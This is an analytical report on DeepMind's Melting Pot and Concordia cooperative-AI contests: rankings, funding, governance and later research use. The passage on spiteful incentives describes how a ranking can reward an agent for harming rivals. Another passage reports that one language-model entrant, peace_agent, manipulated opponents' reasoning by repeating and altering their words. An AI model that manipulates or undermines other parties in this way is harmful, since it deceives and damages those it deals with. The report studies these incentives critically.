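The figure of five comes from a regression that adjusted for scenario difficulty and estimated the uncertainty in each agent's advantage over the baseline. Five agents had an advantage large enough that chance was an unlikely explanation. Most of the rest were either about as good as the baseline or significantly worse. Some of the other ten that ranked above it may have been better, but the evidence was too weak to tell. The lower number is therefore the better-supported count of teams that improved on a ready-made agent.

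### The final round

Smith and colleagues say in one place that five agents reached the final and in another that six did. Their results list the five submissions with the highest Elo ratings and a sixth agent, the baseline rational_agent, which had not qualified. The organisers presumably added it for comparison.

These agents played with one another in the same scenarios, a format known as cross-play. The order changed considerably:

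| Agent | First-round Elo | First-round place | Final Elo | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |

The organisers recalculated the ratings for the final, so only the places are comparable between rounds.

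Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won the contest. His laboratory, AIML-K, explains in its announcement, *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, that his agent weighed the expected reward of each action against the common ground between the agents. MegaMind dropped from first place to last, behind the baseline it had comfortably beaten in the first round. Its method of choosing a personality to match its opponents may have worked better against the organisers' fairly simple bots than against other entrants' agents, though Smith and colleagues do not test this explanation.

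They did check whether the ranking depended on Elo by applying several voting methods, which treat the agents as candidates in an election. Copeland's method, for example, counts how many rivals each agent beats head to head. In the final, three such methods produced the same first three places as Elo but ranked MegaMind fourth and the baseline last, so MegaMind's defeat by the baseline is less certain than Cha's victory.

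The choice of ranking method mattered more in the first round. Copeland's method would have placed Cha's agent second, but Ranked Pairs, which gives priority to the most decisive head-to-head results, would have placed it eighth. An experimental method that treated every run as a separate election would have placed it 13th. The final had five places, so Cha's agent, the eventual winner, would have missed it under either of the last two methods. The agent that came seventh by Elo would have qualified under Copeland's method.

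The final is therefore fairly good evidence of which of the five finalists' agents did best with the others, but much weaker evidence that these five were the best of the 25.

### Rankings that reward harming rivals

Another weakness of a ranked tournament is that participants can benefit from each other's failure if they are ranked against the agents they play with. Carnegie Mellon University researcher Caspar Oesterheld explains this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

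A ranked tournament intended to find cooperative agents could reward spite. Suppose agent A has 50 points, agent B has 52, and A can give up 1 point to make B lose 5. Without a ranking, A would have no reason to do this. In a ranked tournament, it puts A ahead, 49 to 47, although the two agents together lose 6 points.

Oesterheld contrasts this with paying participants in proportion to their points, which would remove the problem but is rarely practical. This is because people would be paid merely for entering, and because much of the reward for winning is prestige, which organisers cannot distribute as they choose.

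How much spite matters depends on the game and the number of contestants. Oesterheld thinks the problem is probably minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt each other without losing much themselves, though more complicated games are likely to offer more such ways. Harming a random opponent also helps less in a large field, because that opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. With only two participants, the contest becomes a game of pure conflict. The same can happen in a larger field if only two participants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other.

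Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Each agent plays only with members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only against members of its own. Since an agent doesn't compete for rank with the agents it meets, it gains no advantage by harming them.

The drawback is less information. With 40 entrants, each agent would meet 20 opponents instead of 39, so its average result would depend more on luck. Outsiders could also bring the problem back by combining the groups into a single unofficial ranking, if people came to care about that ranking. Organisers could make this harder by publishing fewer details of the scores, but then other researchers would learn less from them.

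The Concordia final had the features that Oesterheld warns about. Its five entrants played together and were ranked against one another, with $10,000 in prizes for the top performers. Free-form conversation also offers many ways to do harm, such as spreading a rumour that ruins a rival's deal. But a language-model agent in the role of a fruit merchant might have had trouble working out which other characters were its main rivals.

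The first round was different because the other players were the organisers' bots and, in resident mode, copies of the entrant's own agent. None of them was competing for a place, so an agent could not improve its rank by reducing their returns, but it could by exploiting them to raise its own. The designers of peace_agent, which did not reach the final, described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment" and had their agent manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what they said. This looks more like exploitation than spite, and splitting the entrants into groups would not have prevented it. A score that also counted the bots' returns would have discouraged it more directly.

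There is no clear evidence that spite affected the final. None of the five finalists' descriptions of their agents mentions harming a rival, although MegaMind's designers wrote of choosing a personality to "counter opponents". The incentive would matter more if the contest were repeated with stronger models, which might be better at identifying rivals and finding subtle ways to undermine them.

Splitting five finalists into groups of two and three would leave each with only two or three opponents, too few for a reliable ranking. The organisers could instead have split all 25 entrants at the start. They could also have followed Oesterheld's principle by having the finalists play with the 20 eliminated agents, whose code the organisers already had, and ranking the finalists on those results, so that no finalist would meet a rival. This would take more computing time and show less about how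 the strongest agents behave with one another.

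## Who paid for the work and who made the decisions

CAIF supplied most of the funding for which figures have been published, while Google DeepMind supplied software, staff and computing support. CAIF is a charity and has to publish accounts, so its spending is fairly easy to follow. Google DeepMind's contribution is harder to value because neither organisation has put a monetary value on the time the company's researchers spent building the suites and organising the contests.

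### What the contests cost

The largest published item is a $134,175 grant to MIT for the 2023 Melting Pot contest, listed among the Cooperative AI Foundation's awards up to December 2024. The grant went to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor and one of the contest's organisers. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) gives the amount as £110,044.

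| Contest | Contribution | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Grant to MIT | $134,175 | CAIF |
| 2023 | Prizes | $10,000 | CAIF and Google DeepMind, as joint sponsors |
| 2023 | Computing credits for entrants | Up to $50,000 | CAIF and Google DeepMind, as joint sponsors |
| 2023 | Travel grants | $10,000 | No separate source given |
| 2023 | Computing for the evaluation | Unpublished | AIcrowd |
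| 2024 | Prizes | $10,000 | No separate source given |
| 2024 | Travel grants | $10,000 | No separate source given |
| 2024 | Computing support for entrants | $33,000 | Google DeepMind's co-sponsorship |
| Both | Software and DeepMind's staff time | Unpublished | Google DeepMind |
| Both | CAIF's staff time | Unpublished | CAIF |

The 2023 figures may overlap, because CAIF's description of the MIT grant mentions the prize pool. The grant may have paid for the prizes, and perhaps for the credits and travel as well. The published support came to $134,175 if the grant covered all three, or $204,175 if it covered none of them and the organisers gave out everything they had offered. AIcrowd may also have charged for some of its services.

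The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) organised the Concordia contest itself, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), and made no comparable grant for it. The accounts therefore combine the contest's costs with those of a summer school, a retreat and other work, under headings such as events (£249,931) and staff (£381,545).

The contest's website advertised $50,000 in computing credits for 2024 entrants, but the Cooperative AI Foundation later reported that entrants had received $33,000 in computing support "thanks to DeepMind's co-sponsorship". If both figures refer to the same fund, about a third went unspent, even though most of the teams surveyed had been short of computing power. It is unclear from the foundation's wording whether DeepMind paid the whole $33,000.

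DeepMind's unpublished contribution could easily be worth more than all of this. If an engineer cost the company $300,000 a year, six months of that engineer's time would cost more than the MIT grant. Several people had worked on Melting Pot for years before the contest.

CAIF did not depend on Google for income while the contests were running. In 2023 it received £1,948,409 in donations, all from Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic Ventures). In 2024 the same funder gave $3.0 million, practically all of that year's £2,360,012 in donations. CAIF also received £21,393 for events in 2023 and £7,038 in 2024, but did not name the payers. Even if all of that money came from Google, it was about 1% of CAIF's income in 2023 and less in 2024.

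### The organisers and their employers

The Cooperative AI Foundation's website lists nine organisers for 2023 and fourteen for 2024. DeepMind employed four of the 2023 organisers and seven of the 2024 organisers.

| Main affiliation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Joel Leibo, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, John Agapiou, Jayd Matyas | The same four, with Alexander Vezhnevets, Danny Karmon and Minsuk Chang |
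| CAIF | Lewis Hammond, Jesse Clifton | Hammond, Clifton, Chandler Smith |
| MIT | Rakshit Trivedi, Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Trivedi |
| Anthropic and University College London | Akbir Khan | Khan |
| UC Berkeley | None | Marwa Abdulhai |
| University College London | None | Oliver Slumbers |

Hammond was also a doctoral student at Oxford, and by 2024 Clifton was also lead researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit. Each contest had an advisory board made up mostly of academics. Natasha Jaques, who served on both boards, was a professor at the University of Washington and also worked at Google DeepMind.

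### Who made each decision

The contest reports usually attribute decisions to the organisers as a group. They don't show who proposed an option or who could have blocked it.

| Decision | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the software | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Picking the substrates | The organisers, from DeepMind's suite | The organisers |
| Defining the score | DeepMind's researchers in 2021; the organisers kept it | The organisers |
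| Building the hidden opponents | The organisers, using DeepMind's methods | The organisers |
| Choosing the language model | Not applicable | The organisers, who chose Google's Gemma 2 |
| Running the evaluation | AIcrowd's servers | The organisers |
| Designing the agents under test | Entrants | Entrants |
| Writing the report | 26 authors, led by Trivedi of MIT | 18 main authors, led by Smith of CAIF |

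When the other organisers joined the project in 2023, its games, main score and baselines already existed. Trivedi and colleagues explain that even the background agents were either identical to those in the original Melting Pot papers or produced in the same way.

The charity and the universities decided more in 2024, including the score and the language model. But Google DeepMind kept changing the library during the contest, and entrants had to adapt whether or not they agreed with the changes. CAIF wrote afterwards that it was hard to run a competition on code submissions "while the codebase is continuously evolving".

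Google DeepMind had less control over how the results were presented. The Melting Pot report has 26 authors, of whom five gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and nine were contestants. The Concordia report, by Smith and colleagues, has 18 main authors, eight of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research. Neither first author worked for the company. DeepMind's researchers put their names to both reports, which discuss weaknesses in the contests at length.

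### Where CAIF's research grants went

Contests were only a small part of what CAIF funded. Its list up to December 2024 describes 12 grants, and a second list from July 2025 adds five. The tally below is based on what each grant's summary mentions, with other currencies converted at round rates of $1.25 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and $0.10 to the Swedish krona.

| What the summary mentions | Grants to December 2024 | Grants added in July 2025 | Total | Share of money |
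|---|---|---|---|---|
| A DeepMind suite | 2 ($0.15m) | 0 | 2 ($0.15m) | 4% |
| Another named or planned environment | 2 ($0.74m) | 1 ($0.15m) | 3 ($0.89m) | 24% |
| Neither | 8 ($2.24m) | 4 ($0.41m) | 12 ($2.65m) | 72% |
| All grants | 12 ($3.13m) | 5 ($0.56m) | 17 ($3.69m) | 100% |

The two grants that mention Melting Pot make up 4.7% of the money on the first list. One is the MIT grant, and the other was £10,000 to Akbir Khan, one of the contest's organisers, for research on agents that influence how others learn. CAIF describes a faster version of some Melting Pot scenarios as "related but independent work", so the MIT grant may be the only one that directly paid for work on a DeepMind suite. No grant on either list mentions Concordia.

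The second row contains three projects:

- The University of Washington and UC Berkeley received $450,000 to study cooperation and negotiation in language models, including a new benchmark environment for conversations with people.
- The University of Washington received $293,574 for research on how norms emerge among agents, using environments such as GovSim, a simulation of shared resources.
- New York University received $150,974 to study how agents adapt to new teams in Welfare Diplomacy, a negotiation game.

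Two other projects are borderline. Researchers at the University of Michigan are trying to standardise how cooperativeness is measured, and a Harvard project uses coalition-building games to study humanitarian negotiations. Counting both as work on other environments would raise that row to $1.46 million, or 39% of the total. Most of the remaining grants paid for theory, experiments with human participants or policy research. These include $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon and $123,682 for work at Cornell on how to define an agent's intentions.

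The lists are incomplete. CAIF warned on both that recent grants might be missing, and noted on the second that it had made four more in 2025 that it had not yet described. The lists also leave out its PhD fellowships, which cost £278,142 in 2024. And a researcher might use Melting Pot even if the grant summary doesn't mention it. The tally is therefore better evidence of what CAIF set out to fund than of which software its grantees used.

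Even so, CAIF seems unlikely to have a large hidden preference for DeepMind's suites. In 2024, the year of the Concordia contest, it received about 350 applications in its main grant programme and funded three. The universities it paid under research grants that year were Harvard, Michigan and Washington, and none of the project summaries mentions Concordia or Melting Pot.

The contests may still have had a large influence relative to their share of the budget. CAIF listed the 2023 contest among its "flagship events and projects", and contests reach people who would not apply for a grant.

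### Board members, advisers and job changes

Allan Dafoe, who also worked at DeepMind, chaired CAIF's board during both contests. The board changed considerably in 2025:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic resigned |
| 15 May 2025 | Gillian Hadfield succeeded Dafoe as chair; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, joined |
| 6 June 2025 | Ruairi Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton joined |
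| 30 October 2025 | CAIF announced that Thore Graepel had joined |

Graepel co-wrote both the 2020 research agenda and the first Melting Pot paper. According to Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, he had worked at DeepMind, left for the biotechnology company Altos Labs, and "recently returned to Google DeepMind" when he became a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). CAIF's website lists six trustees, including Dafoe and Graepel, who work at Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz, who is at Microsoft. Three of CAIF's seven advisers, Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Natasha Jaques, also list posts at Google DeepMind.

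Graepel's appointment came almost a year after the Concordia contest, so it cannot explain how either contest came about. It is more relevant to decisions made since then, including the 2026 funding call.

Two contest organisers also changed jobs. Clifton, formerly a research analyst at CAIF, became a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's main funder, as well as a trustee. Smith led the Concordia report as a CAIF researcher. His byline on CAIF's summary of the contest now gives his affiliations as Oxford and Google DeepMind, but a CAIF seminar listing for November 2026 gives them as Oxford and CAIF. These sources do not show when he began working with DeepMind or in what role.

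CAIF's first chief executive came from outside this circle. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced the appointment, from October 2026, of Brigit Goebelbecker, previously a strategy principal at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Connections like these are common in a small field, where the people best able to judge a proposal have often worked with the applicants. Three current CAIF advisers, Conitzer, Jaques and Jakob Foerster of Oxford, led or co-led grants worth about 37% of the money on the first list. CAIF planned to give advisers official roles only in 2024, after those three grants had begun. Still, the overlap between advisers and grant recipients means that rules on who may take part in a decision matter in practice.

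### Approval rules and conflicts of interest

In 2023 CAIF's executive team could approve grants of less than £200,000, and the trustees decided on larger ones. A committee that included external advisers made recommendations. If those rules applied when CAIF approved the MIT grant, the executive team was responsible for the decision. Hammond, who was acting executive director for part of 2023, was also organising the contest.

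The 2024 accounts describe a stricter rule, under which trustees decide on any grant above £50,000. A grant the size of MIT's would now go to the board, where two members work for the company whose software the contest used. Either route can therefore involve someone connected to the project, which makes the rules on when such people must step aside important.

The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists two CAIF policies on conflicts of interest, one general and one for trustees, but CAIF appears not to have published the text of either. It has published one relevant rule for its grant programme. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, its advisers, affiliates and contractors may apply for grants, external reviewers "play an important role" in assessing their applications, and trustees may see applications "if necessary".

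That rule covers an adviser who wants a grant, but not a trustee who has to vote on a project that would benefit the trustee's employer without paying it anything, as a contest using DeepMind's software might. The accounts for 2023 and 2024 report no related-party transactions, but that term generally covers dealings with trustees, their close families and organisations they control. An employer's donated software or staff time would not normally count.

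GovAI, the research organisation that Dafoe founded, has been more open than CAIF about conflicts of interest. Its published rules mention Dafoe's job at DeepMind and call for staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict. CAIF may well have equivalent rules, but outsiders cannot check what they require. There is no evidence that anyone broke any such rules.

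### The $10 million call of 2026

On 11 June 2026 CAIF, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of large groups of AI agents. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the call. The funders invited proposals in four areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds, meaning realistic environments for experiments, such as virtual marketplaces and simulated workflows that span several organisations.
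- The science of agent networks, including how groups of agents acquire new abilities, become unstable or fail.
- Agent infrastructure, meaning the systems for identity, reputation and commitment that agents use when they deal with one another.
- Oversight and control of groups of agents already in use.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in the first tier or between $300,000 and $1 million in the second, for projects of one to two years. The full budget would pay for ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. For-profit companies could join a project but not lead one.

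Schmidt Sciences manages the process, but the supporting organisations consider applications jointly, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The criteria include scientific quality, potential impact and "philanthropic fit", meaning why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. The organisation that funds a project can attach its own conditions to the award. The call does not state how much of the $10 million each partner is providing or how they settle disagreements, so DeepMind's influence on the final selection is unclear.

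Google DeepMind also helped shape the questions. The call names three papers as its inspiration, one each from DeepMind, ARIA and CAIF. DeepMind's paper argues that very capable AI could emerge from networks of specialised agents instead of a single system, and the call's emphasis on networks reflects that concern. But CAIF and ARIA had come to related concerns through their own work, so the call was not simply DeepMind's agenda funded by others.

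Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone" and that it wanted to support independent researchers. The testbed grants would let those researchers make choices that DeepMind's staff had made, alone or with others, in the contests. For example, a university team that built a simulated marketplace could decide what the agents trade, how to score them and which models to test, including Google's. Schmidt Sciences typically claims no ownership of what its grantees produce.

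DeepMind's influence would come earlier, when the funders decide which testbeds to pay for. A team that wanted to study price-fixing by commercial agents might soften its proposal if it thought a company among the funders would object, and nobody outside the team would know. Having several funders reduces this risk, as long as no single company can veto a proposal. Funders can also influence a team after the award. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts and reviews progress before deciding on each new one, so a team has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

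The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. As of late October, the Cooperative AI Foundation had not named any winners on its blog, where the most recent post was from 9 September.

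## What outside researchers used, changed and replaced

When Google DeepMind (2021) announced Melting Pot, it hoped the suite would become "a standard benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning". Outside researchers have since used both Melting Pot and Concordia, but most of those discussed below took only the games or the simulation software and designed their own tests.

### Stars, forks and downloads

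DeepMind publishes the code for both suites on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Users can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. The figures below come from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. Those for Concordia are on its page *gdm-concordia*. Most of the figures date from around August 2025, and those for code changes cover the year to about mid-2025.

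| Measure | Melting Pot | Concordia | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 729 | 1,007 | Whether the person ever ran the software |
| Forks | 139 | 211 | Whether anyone changed the copy |
| Downloads in a month | 1,283 | 2,768 | How many were repeat or automated installations |
| Code changes in a year | 64 | 574 | Whether anyone outside the company needed them |

Concordia had overtaken Melting Pot on every measure, although it came out more than two years later. It had 899 GitHub stars in June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and 1,133 by January 2026, according to SourcePulse's *concordia by google-deepmind*. Its lead may reflect the general move from reinforcement learning to language models as much as the merits of either suite.

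Outsiders wrote little of the code. Excluding automated updates, three DeepMind researchers made 94% of the changes to Melting Pot that Ecosyste.ms had recorded by about mid-2025, and four made 94% of those to Concordia. The licence allows anyone to alter the suites, but a few DeepMind employees decided what went into the official versions.

Academics more often measure influence by citations, which include both use and mention. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the original Melting Pot paper as number 735 in its references, and *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a paper about automated planning, also cites it. A citation count would give these the same weight as a paper whose authors spent weeks training agents on the suite.

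### What 15 papers kept

Seven searches of arXiv, a server for research papers, and further web searches in early December 2026 found 15 works that used one of the suites or rebuilt its games. Thirteen of them date from 2025 or 2026.

| What the work kept | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Melting Pot's own test scenarios | 2 |
| Melting Pot's games, with a different held-out test | 2 |
| Only Melting Pot's games | 6 |
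| Melting Pot's game designs, rebuilt in new code | 1 |
| Concordia's software | 4 |

The searches did not screen authors by employer. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote three of the works, so at most 12 are independent of the company. The sample also over-represents papers that mention a suite prominently. It is good enough to show the range of uses, but its proportions are only rough.

Tešić and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 contest, which Leibo co-wrote, is one of the two works that kept the test scenarios. The other, *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), tests a language-model agent in four Melting Pot environments. The agent forms hypotheses about what the other players are trying to do and acts on a hypothesis once it has predicted their behaviour well enough. Its prompts contain no information about the strategies the background agents might follow, but descriptions of the scenarios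 could have been in the language model's training data, since DeepMind had published them. Melting Pot's designers did not have to consider this in 2021, when agents began each game knowing nothing.

Two other works kept the idea of a held-out test but withheld something different. One of them, *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), takes six Melting Pot games, including Clean Up, Chicken and Stag Hunt, trains agents on five and tests them on the sixth. This addresses whether social skills carry over from one game to another, a question Melting Pot's designers had set aside.

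*Molten Pot*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of past behaviour and cannot practise. This matters where practice would be costly or dangerous, as it would be for a car learning to merge in traffic. The benchmark contains about a terabyte of recorded play from 47 scenarios in five Melting Pot games, and it has three levels of difficulty:

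- The agent learns from one scenario and faces the same background population in the test.
- It learns from recordings of every scenario in a game and has to cope with varied partners without being told which kind it is facing.
- It faces kinds of partner that were missing from its training data.

Four standard offline algorithms showed clear weaknesses, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* calls a "social robustness gap". Molten Pot's third level is close to the held-out test in the original Melting Pot, released five years earlier, and gives that test a new purpose.

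### Games without the original test

The largest group used Melting Pot's games and left out its background agents. *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) is a clear example. Its agents learn to predict how the game will develop, practise on imagined sequences of events and send one another information through a neural network. Toledo and Prorok dropped the test scenarios because they wanted to study cooperative performance, not social generalisation. They also gave every agent the same reward, the sum of all agents' individual rewards.

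The shared reward removes the conflict of interest. In a public-goods game, a player rewarded with the group's total gains by contributing rather than free riding, because each contribution increases that total. *CoDreamer* is useful evidence about communication within a team, a subject neglected in Melting Pot. Its agents learned from 500,000 steps of play, compared with the billion that DeepMind's baseline agents had needed. They beat a standard algorithm that never scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the results provide no evidence about whether agents with different interests would cooperate.

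*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) changes the games' incentives even more. In its version of Commons Harvest, four players each try to collect at least one apple and never be zapped. Only the first apple earns a reward, which removes the original dilemma because nobody has a reason to strip the trees bare. In its version of Territory, two players race to claim the first resource. The winner receives 1 point and the loser −1, which turns a mixed-motive game into one of pure conflict.

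The other works in this group had varied aims:

- *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trains small language models to play Clean Up and Commons Harvest by choosing from a menu of options. Before training, they scored zero.
- *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) uses Commons Harvest to test a method for steering agents towards outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.
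- *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains a single network to play characters with different personalities, with video games in mind. From the way a character behaved in Clean Up, the method identified the right one of ten personalities 69% of the time, against 10% by chance.
- Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, study how self-interested agents can be before cooperation breaks down. Leibo is one of the authors.

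Researchers also concentrated on a few games. At least eight of the 11 works based on Melting Pot used Clean Up or Commons Harvest, though the suite has over 50 substrates. Both games were in use before Melting Pot existed, so their popularity is not due to the suite alone. Willis and colleagues call them "standard benchmarks" for social dilemmas and cite examples of their use from 2019 and 2020. Eugene Vinitsky, an outside developer, published open-source versions of both with several colleagues in 2019.

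DeepMind also had a large part in that earlier history. In 2017, its researchers turned Commons Harvest into a game for learning agents, building on laboratory experiments with human participants that the political economist Elinor Ostrom and others published in 2010. Any influence the company had on which dilemmas academics study came partly through individual papers, years before it released a suite or sponsored a contest.

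### Concordia as a laboratory for social science

Concordia's outside users kept its software, but several restricted the freedom of action that distinguishes its agents from Melting Pot's. *Doing Things with Words* (2025), which studies whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs and intentions, has agents choose from a list of possible actions. A separate component then determines which other agents the action affects, and how. This gives the game master fewer chances to misinterpret an agent's intended action.

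*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) divides its simulations into scenes, each with a fixed location, set characters and planned events. The characters can say what they like, but the order of events follows the procedure of a laboratory experiment. This makes it easier to tell which part of the procedure changed a character's attitude.

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) uses Concordia's modular design to compare agents built from different sets of components. It simulates experiments in which people can punish those who break a norm. Every agent runs on the language model GPT-4o, and the software tracks the money. One component prompts the agent to consider "what kind of person their interaction partner is and how they might ...". If adding it brought the results closer to those of human participants, that would be some evidence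 that such reasoning matters in the experiment. It would be weaker evidence about the human mind, since a language model might reach a similar result in a different way.

In these three studies, researchers used Concordia to investigate theories about people. The contest organisers used it to rank agents by how well they cooperate, which none of these studies does.

### A version for people who don't program

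Ng Chong of United Nations University built the Concordia Simulation Builder, a web interface that lets people set up a simulation by filling in forms. According to the university's project page, even a standard example with two to four agents takes 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python without it, and one with its own game master and payoffs can take 1,600. Researchers in law, politics or development studies are unlikely to write that much code to try out an idea.

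United Nations University introduced the interface in May 2026 and published its source code in July. The university says the release includes 38 templates, some adapted from DeepMind's examples and others on subjects such as cybersecurity, policy analysis and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Users can run a simulation many times with different settings and export the results for analysis in Excel or a statistics program. They can choose among models from several companies or run one on their own computers. If a simulation fails, they can resume it from the last checkpoint.

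Being able to repeat a simulation with different settings is particularly valuable because Concordia's results can depend heavily on them. The interface also installs a fixed copy of Concordia, so two groups using it are more likely to get comparable results, but they have to wait for the university to adopt any later corrections from DeepMind.

Ease of use carries a risk, because the sample simulations come with AI-written analysis reports that a newcomer might accept without reading the underlying conversations. In the 2024 contest, an AI-written summary praised the cooperative intent of a fruit seller whose offers would have lost her money.

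### Did contest entrants continue to work on cooperation?

After the Concordia contest, Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, developed CoopEval. He also describes a second study, on whether agents cooperate more when told that their partner makes similar decisions. Tewolde now holds a PhD fellowship from CAIF.

Tewolde had reasons besides the contest to study the subject, though his career looks like a success for it. He credits Vincent Conitzer with helping to drive the research, and Conitzer had been building a laboratory on the foundations of cooperation at Carnegie Mellon since 2021. The study of similar agents builds on work that Caspar Oesterheld and others published in 2023, a year before the contest. CAIF may well have influenced Tewolde, but its grant to Conitzer's laboratory or its fellowship could have done so as easily as the contest.

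*Molten Pot* shows that researchers can join the field without competing in a contest. Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town, who had earlier co-written a paper on making multi-agent learning more efficient, presented the benchmark at a CAIF seminar on 21 May 2026, according to an announcement by CAIF's NataliaFA. The seminar was part of a series featuring the charity's fellows.

Such examples, however many there are, cannot show what people would have done without the contests. Researchers who already care about cooperation are more likely to enter a contest about it, and they would probably publish more on the subject afterwards than other researchers even if taking part had not influenced them.

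The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) could get better evidence from its own records. Its timetable for the 2023 Melting Pot contest shows that teams applied for computing credits and the organisers selected some to receive them. Researchers could compare the later work of teams that narrowly received credits with that of teams that narrowly missed out, since the two groups were probably similar to begin with. This would show the effect of the credits, but not of the contest itself. To measure the contest's effect, CAIF would need to look at people who wanted to enter but were prevented by something unrelated to their interest in cooperation, such as exams.

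### The costs of using Melting Pot

Melting Pot is free but can be expensive to run. In *SocialJax* (2025), Guo, Shi and colleagues, at King's College London and other institutions, say that training agents on it quickly takes more than 1,000 processors. They also point out that DeepMind never published its code for the baseline algorithms A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. Without that code, outsiders could download the games and the background agents but could not rerun the training that produced the reference scores.

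Melting Pot also depends on Lab2D, DeepMind's engine for two-dimensional worlds. According to Beattie and colleagues, each world's behaviour is written in the programming language Lua, whereas most machine-learning researchers work in Python. DeepMind supplies ready-made versions for Linux and macOS, but users of other systems may have to build the engine themselves.

Other developers have removed some of these obstacles. Shimmy, a package from the Farama Foundation, converts Melting Pot's games to PettingZoo, a widely used standard format for multi-agent environments. An algorithm written for that format can run on Melting Pot and then on an unrelated game with few changes. According to Shimmy's documentation, Melting Pot still does not run on Windows, and users cannot "seed" it, which would fix the random events in a game so that it could be replayed exactly. Without seeding, it is harder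 to track down errors or compare two agents under identical conditions.

Maintenance of Melting Pot slowed after the 2023 contest, although DeepMind had planned in 2021 to maintain and extend it in the coming years. Version 2.4.0, from December 2024, was still the newest release in June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. Of the 48 changes proposed in the year to about September 2025, 46 came from a bot that updates the suite's software dependencies. DeepMind had not archived the project by then and had last updated the code on 1 August 2025.

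A benchmark does not need constant changes, and results from different years are easier to compare when it stays the same. But it can stop working when the software it depends on changes. One of Melting Pot's training examples, for instance, requires a particular version of Ray, a library for running programs on many processors. A group starting a three-year project on the suite has to consider whether anyone at DeepMind will fix it if it breaks in the second year.

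The group could fix it without asking permission because both suites have an Apache 2.0 licence. The licence allows anyone to copy, alter and redistribute the code, even commercially, if they keep the required notices. DeepMind therefore can't withdraw existing versions from people who already use them or stop anyone from using them to build a competitor.

### Faster versions in JAX

Several researchers rewrote the games in JAX, a library that can run thousands of copies of a game in parallel, along with the learning algorithm, on a graphics processor (GPU). JAX is an open-source Google product, so the rewrites made researchers less dependent on DeepMind's game engine, but they still relied on Google's software.

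SocialJax has nine environments, most of them derived from Melting Pot. Guo and colleagues measured its speed against the original on the same machine, with one Nvidia A100 GPU and 14 processor cores:

| Test | Melting Pot 2.0 | SocialJax |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, one copy | 12,000 steps per second | 2,000 |
| Coins, 4,096 copies | Not measured | 3,400,000 |
| Clean Up, one copy | 2,700 steps per second | 1,100 |
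| Clean Up, 4,096 copies | Not measured | 610,000 |
| Training for a billion steps on Coins | 150 or 1,300 hours, depending on the training library | Within 3 hours |

SocialJax is faster than Melting Pot only when it runs many copies of a game at once; a single copy runs more slowly. With 4,096 copies, SocialJax simulates Clean Up about 226 times as fast as one copy in Melting Pot. That figure overstates the advantage, because Melting Pot can also run copies in parallel. If Melting Pot ran a copy at full speed on each of the 14 processor cores, SocialJax would be about 16 times as fast.

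The training times are more relevant to a researcher's budget. On Coins, SocialJax was about 50 times as fast as Melting Pot with one training library and about 430 times as fast with the other. Guo and colleagues give a range of 50 to 140 times for Clean Up. These figures cover all of training, so they reflect differences in the learning software as well as the games. SocialJax also gives agents an 11-by-11 grid of numbers instead of an image. This is a small loss, since all the academic entrants in the 2023 contest had shrunk their images to the same size.

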